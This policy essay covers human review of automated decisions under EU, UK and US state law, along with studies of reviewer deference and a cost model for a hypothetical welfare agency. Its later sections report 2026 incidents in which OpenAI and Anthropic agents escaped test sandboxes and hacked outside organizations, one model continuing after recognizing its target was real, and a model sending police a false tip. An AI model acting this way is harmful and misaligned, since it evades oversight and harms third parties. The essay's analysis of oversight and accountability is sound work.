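The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European law at issue in the SCHUFA case. It restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organization can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly agrees. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

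The SCHUFA ruling made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by adding an employee at the end of the process, but the Court did not say how often employees must depart from a score before the rule stops applying.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting its output too much, disregard that output and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

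The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. An applicant may therefore deal with a human only if she asks for one after being refused.

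Colorado's law also provides for review after a refusal. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the law, a company has 30 days to describe the technology's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) warns employers that having someone check every output does not exempt them.

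California's rules, by contrast, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, according to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*. This gives companies there a reason to add a human reviewer at the end of the process, even if the reviewer achieves nothing.

Colorado's law also divides fault between developers and deployers when someone sues over discrimination under the state's existing laws, so each is liable for its own share. Holland & Knight note that developers are not liable when a deployer uses a system in a way they did not intend, and that neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the developer 40%. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $60,000,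 because the new law does not make the employer cover the rest.

The law excludes fraud prevention, and the state's lawyers say it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The invented welfare agency would probably fall outside it on both grounds. It is also uncertain when companies will have to comply. Colorado adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, but the AI developer xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that, under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it. xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion.

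### How well reviewers perform

All these laws assume that a person can spot a machine's mistakes. Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, examined that assumption in 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. He concludes that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors escape accountability. Frontline staff may then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame instead.

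Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overruling a right one. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) observed the first kind of failure in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had 528 people choose job candidates, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI. With no AI, or a neutral one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one racial group, participants favored that group too, up to 90% of the time. Expertise does not fully prevent such errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

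Other experiments found much less deference. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2019 study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They had made their predictions before the advice arrived, and people may be slower to abandon a view they have committed to. An agency could require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the score. That would take longer, and the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it would reduce deference.

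Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, they found no evidence of this. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype about the person being judged, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A reviewer with this bias would let through the errors that hurt minorities and catch some of the others, so adding human review could make the outcomes more biased.

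The third experiment, on civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade as officials forget the scandal.

The evidence on overruling algorithms is no more reassuring. *Man and machine* cites several studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations. In one study of sentencing, a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

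The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to dramatic events. This is the best argument for human review, but it only supports review by particular people. A law that lets every official overrule the algorithm will mostly give that power to people who use it badly, unless someone tracks whose corrections turn out to be right.

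Human review can also make predictions less accurate. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw a risk score predicted defendants' behavior more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the score alone. An agency that wants only accurate predictions would therefore do better without the reviewer. But a reviewer's job may instead be to catch errors, such as someone else's payslips in a claimant's file, and skill at predicting crime hardly matters for that.

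Much of this research uses artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that writing on oversight consists largely of such controlled studies or general theory, so little is known about what overseers do all day. One practical test, from *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on a field experiment in college admissions, is whether the same applicant would get a different decision if the reviewer saw a different score. An agency could run this test by giving two staff members the same file with different scores, without needing to know whether the claimant had cheated. If the decision usually followed the score, the outcome would depend on the score more than on the reviewer's judgment.

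### Four minutes or an hour

At the hypothetical welfare agency, the software flags 5,850 people, of whom 4,950 are honest. A caseworker who spends four minutes on each file needs 390 hours to review them all (5,850 × 4 ÷ 60). Spending an hour on each file takes 5,850 hours. If staff cost $40 an hour, the quick review costs $15,600 and the careful one $234,000.

In four minutes, the caseworker can read the score, the main reasons for the flag and perhaps a page of the claimant's history. She cannot phone an employer or work out why two records don't match. In an hour, she can compare payslips with tax records, call the claimant and notice that the system has merged two people with the same name. Some files would still take longer, because employers don't always answer.

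The agency will probably choose four minutes, because that saves $218,400 and it can truthfully say in either case that a person reviewed every flag. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green makes a similar point about the people who check automated decisions to ban email accounts, saying that they are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

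Suppose the quick review clears 5% of the honest claimants, the careful one clears 80%, and neither clears anyone who cheated. The careful review then spares about 3,700 more honest people, and takes about an hour and a half of staff time for each of them. Most people would think that time well spent if it keeps someone from losing their rent money. But the agency has to pay for the staff time, while the harm from mistakes falls on the claimants.

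The quick review also produces misleading evidence. The caseworker would confirm about 96% of the flags, and the director could present this as proof that human experts nearly always agree with the system. But about 84% of the people whose flags the caseworker confirmed would be innocent.

Raising the threshold could achieve as much as careful review. With the higher threshold considered earlier, the system would catch 700 cheats instead of 900 but flag only 990 honest people.

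| Threshold | Time per flagged file | Total hours | Cheats caught | Honest people who lose payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Four minutes | 390 | 900 | About 4,700 |
| Current | One hour | 5,850 | 900 | 990 |
| Higher | No review | 0 | 700 | 990 |
| Higher | One hour | 1,690 | 700 | 198 |

Raising the threshold protects as many honest people as 5,850 hours of careful review and needs no reviewers, but 200 more cheats go undetected. Only the director can decide whether to raise it, and a caseworker could clear innocent people all year without the director ever having to consider that decision.

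### When review is more than a signature

A reviewer needs the power to change the decision. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) defined meaningful human review as requiring a trained reviewer who can approve, change or override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind the output. At the welfare agency, this would mean telling the caseworker that about 85% of flagged claimants are innocent, which would cost nothing and might change how she reads every file.

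Formal authority to override an AI decision means little if using it damages a reviewer's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding must not harm staff's careers when employers measure how many cases they get through. Managers can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. If confirming a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a written report, a caseworker with 100 files a day will learn to prefer confirming. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges more direct pressure, through a target tied to the tool's predictions.

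The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, tried to deal with these pressures. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Companies had to protect reviewers from retaliation and from managers who might steer them. Reviewers had to give reasons specific to the evidence, and companies had to record when each review took place. The draft set no minimum review time, but an investigator could tell from those records if someone had reviewed 15 files in an hour.

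The August draft also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. The October version let reviewers use tools that only summarize or organize information. The change is understandable because some files are hundreds of pages long, but a summary can leave out a payslip that proves a claimant right, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will not know it is missing.

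Businesses object to the cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions are unworkable in practice and that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. He asks for at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The complaint is partly justified, because careful review at the welfare agency takes 15 times as long as quick review. But Colorado requires review only for people who ask. If a tenth of those flagged asked and each review took an hour, the total would be 585 hours.

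Review on request is cheaper partly because it misses people who need it. Most people in the early Robodebt trials never responded to the department. A Colorado company can also refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules require the company to support such a refusal with specific evidence.

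A reviewer may have power, time and information and still be unable to question the rule. The August draft gives two contrasting examples. In one, software rejects a tenant's lease renewal because of past violations, but it has no record that an investigation cleared her of some of them. The reviewer has to consider her evidence. In the other, software rejects a shopper's application for a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the cutoff, and the review ends without anyone having to ask whether the cutoff makes sense.

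Human review can therefore restore accountability for a mistake about one person without holding the person who set the rule accountable, as the tribunal's rulings did during Robodebt. The welfare agency could also send the director a monthly count of overturned flags, with the reasons, and require her to publish a reply. If reviewers overturned most of the flags, she would have to defend the threshold or change it.

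Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight works, before adopting a system. The agency could go ahead only if its case was approved after public review through a democratic process. This puts the burden on the director instead of the caseworker. It also depends on the agency describing the system honestly, which the Robodebt proposal to Australia's Cabinet did not do.

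### Reasons, audits and liability

Giving people reasons is often cheaper than reviewing their files, and it lets them use knowledge that no reviewer has. An agency might write to a claimant that it stopped her payments because an employer reported wages for her in March. If she left that job in January, she will see the mistake in seconds, whereas a caseworker could miss it after an hour. She still needs someone who can restore the payments, so reasons make review more useful but do not replace it.

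Colorado's August draft required companies to give the principal reasons for a refusal and did not allow vague statements about "internal standards or policies". A company that could not explain how its technology had influenced a decision would have broken the rules, which would have discouraged the use of models that nobody can explain. Mondaq reports that the October draft removed the separate requirement to disclose principal reasons. Companies still had to describe the technology's role accurately, but a person can know what role a score played without knowing why it was low.

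An audit is better at finding a bad rule. Suppose an independent team spends an hour on each of 200 flagged files chosen at random. It should find that about 170 of these people are innocent, which suggests that 85% of everyone flagged is innocent, give or take about five percentage points. The audit takes 200 hours, about half as long as the quick review of every file, and produces a figure that the director cannot easily explain away. But it directly helps only the 170 innocent people in the sample. The other 4,780 honest claimants benefit only if the director acts on the finding.

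Liability gives her employer a reason to act. If the agency had to pay $500 to every honest person whose payments it stopped, careful review would save it as much as $1.85 million in compensation compared with quick review, more than eight times the extra staff cost. Unlike a rule about reviewers, liability would also let the agency choose the cheapest way to avoid the harm, which might be a better threshold.

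That calculation assumes everyone claims the money. If fewer than about 12% of the wrongly accused did, quick review would again be cheaper. The families suing UnitedHealth say only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so liability that depends on individual complaints may have little effect on a large institution. Automatic compensation would work better, but the agency would first have to find out whom it had wronged, which requires the careful review or audit it was trying to avoid.

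Liability also has to fall on someone who can pay. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception to the usual rules that would let a victim collect the whole award, less the victim's own share of the fault, from any company or individual that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when jurors move the AI's share of the blame onto a user with no money. Colorado's new law does not create such a right. The exception could make a careless company pay more than its share, but without the exception, the victim bears the loss when another defendant cannot pay.

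When a public agency pays compensation, taxpayers usually fund it, as they did nearly all of it after Robodebt and the Post Office scandal. The director may lose nothing, so compensation alone would not make her answer for the threshold. She would have more to fear from an auditor who reports to parliament and can ask her, by name and in public, why she kept the threshold.

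## Who answers for AI developers and their agents

The hypothetical welfare agency would probably buy its software, or the underlying model, from a developer. An auditor who questioned the agency's director might find that only the developer could explain the mistakes. In 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had to explain harm that their own AI agents had done to other organizations, with no separate deployer to share the blame.

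### The agent incidents of 2026

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken in. It had been testing its models' hacking abilities, and they had left an environment meant to cut them off from the internet.

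In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the incident "should never have occurred". It also wrote that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is true but leaves out the decisions people did make. OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers. One of its teams had noticed an agent getting unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI also did not run its usual monitoring on these tests. The current version of that monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

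OpenAI disclosed all of this itself, so its account is hard to describe as agency laundering. There isn't much of a responsibility gap either. By Thompson's standard, executives are responsible if they should have expected this kind of failure, even if nobody could have predicted the exact route the agents took, which depended on unknown flaws. OpenAI was running the test because it thought the models might be good at breaking into things.

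Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents going back to April, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. One older model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest model stopped.

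Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, so it might have stayed hidden if the company had not disclosed it. That counts against the idea that developers will always use their agents to avoid accountability, although Anthropic looked only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commitment does not settle who would owe compensation if a victim sued.

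By the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had disclosed one of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October, one of Anthropic's models sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

### What regulators have done

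California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment, knowing they were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). News coverage had often said the model went "rogue", as in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Bonta dismissed such stories as science fiction and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

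OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The other labs' incidents partly support this. But if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organizations named in the suit, the penalty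 would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how the company works would probably matter more than the penalty. So far, the suit names no executives, and no court has ruled on it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can force executives to testify, unlike the companies' invited evaluators. It has demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies that it did not name (Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*).

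The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who set agents a hacking test should be liable for any resulting harm, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Developers would then be liable in the way a dog's owner is, and arguments about what the agents "decided" would be largely irrelevant to compensation.

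Both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before they told the public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission asked for more information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, though officially the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales.

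The main legal difficulty is that the EU's AI Act exempts some research, and these were internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption did cover them, a company could answer to the Commission for a model it sells but not for a more dangerous one it uses only internally.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Regulators act after something has gone wrong, and few of them can examine a model in detail. AI companies have therefore invited outside specialists to do it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that these evaluators often get limited access to the models, little information and little time. The companies have also controlled what the public learns. In a trial at OpenAI in summer 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 61-page report for the company but published only a broad summary.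 OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose any removals (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said their account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

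Anthropic gave METR more generous terms, announced on October 15 in the post *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what was redacted.

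Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Regulators choose a bank's examiners and can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR, which can only publish what it finds.

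In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's own program with METR and three other organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering. The same rule applies to redactions.

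Apollo's conversations with employees are more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. Under a condition quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

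Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She and other researchers say the program gives assessors far less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

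Before the Hugging Face attack, the early warning came from employees on one team, but the people in charge did not learn how important it was. Under the restriction on conversations, an assessor with a list of approved contacts might never meet the employee who had noticed something odd.

### The White House accord and state laws

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

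The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Ferguson, one of the officials investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, also helps run their voluntary program as a vice chair of the task force that agreed the hiring deadline with the companies.

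State laws are less detailed about testing, but companies have to obey them. California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate developers of the most capable models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

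A reporting deadline does little good until the company notices the incident. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its intrusions. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and more than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least that much over the past year.

| Check | Who asks the questions | Who publishes | Who can redact | Who can punish |
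|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | METR, without approval | Anthropic, within narrow categories | Nobody directly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio, on a narrow subject | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic | Nobody directly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, about agreed claims | Apollo | OpenAI, if the information is confidential | Nobody directly |
| White House accord | An auditor hired by the company | Apparently left to the company and auditor | Apparently left to the company and auditor | The company's board |
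| State laws | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The company | The company drafts its own framework | The state |

### Who picks the examiners and who controls the companies

Critics object most to the companies choosing who examines them. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get invited back, and other evaluators will notice. Some compare this to the conflicts of interest in accounting, where companies pay the firms that check their books, and want governments to examine AI developers instead (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*).

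METR is partly protected from this because it takes no money from AI companies. The objection is stronger for Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Faculty might still do honest work, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it did.

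The companies have reasonable grounds for secrecy, since their evaluators may also work for rivals and a full description of how a model behaves could help criminals. But a fact can be both a trade secret and essential evidence about a risk, and the company usually makes the first decision about which matters more. METR's right to object publicly usefully limits that power, because a suspicious redaction can then draw public criticism. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR told readers that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. A statement like that helps readers judge a report much better.

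Shareholders can normally replace a company's leaders, but Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against this. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under Anthropic's plan to go public, a single share held by the seven founders' holding company will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. A trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects those directors. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing their vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

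The best argument for this arrangement is that ordinary shareholders might push the company to take more risks. A founder who does not need their votes can delay a profitable model, and the trust can appoint directors who would insist on the delay. But the same protection would also help founders who had become reckless. The public has no vote in either case, and it trusts AI companies less than governments or independent experts to make decisions about AI.

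In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the deal that had let OpenAI complete its for-profit restructuring. The coalition said the deal did not adequately protect the company's nonprofit mission (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). Bonta, whose office allowed the restructuring, is now suing OpenAI.

### Whether these checks amount to accountability

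METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to meeting Bovens's conditions. METR can ask almost anything, reach its own conclusions and embarrass the company by publishing them. Anthropic's obligation to explain itself is the weak point, because the company took it on voluntarily and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement after a bad report. Apollo's position at OpenAI is weaker still, because OpenAI also influences which employees Apollo hears from and what Apollo can publish from those conversations.

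The accord's auditors report to the company's own board, which is agent accountability in Lechterman's terms. Hugging Face and the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into are outsiders. They need forensic accountability, which a private report to another company's directors does not provide.

Only public authorities meet every condition without the developer's permission. The FTC can compel testimony, the Commission can impose fines, and a California judge can order OpenAI to change. But by early December 2026 none of them had reached a judgment about the incidents. They may also struggle to understand the evidence without specialists like METR's, so public authorities and outside evaluators would work better together. A regulator could appoint the evaluators, guarantee their access by law and decide disputes about redactions, which would remove most of the critics' objections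 while protecting real secrets.

Safety evaluations of AI models leave out most of the people who distrust automated decisions. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly look for models that deceive their developers, escape monitoring or help someone build a weapon. If a lender used one of these models to refuse loans, an applicant could not ask outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo to investigate the refusal.
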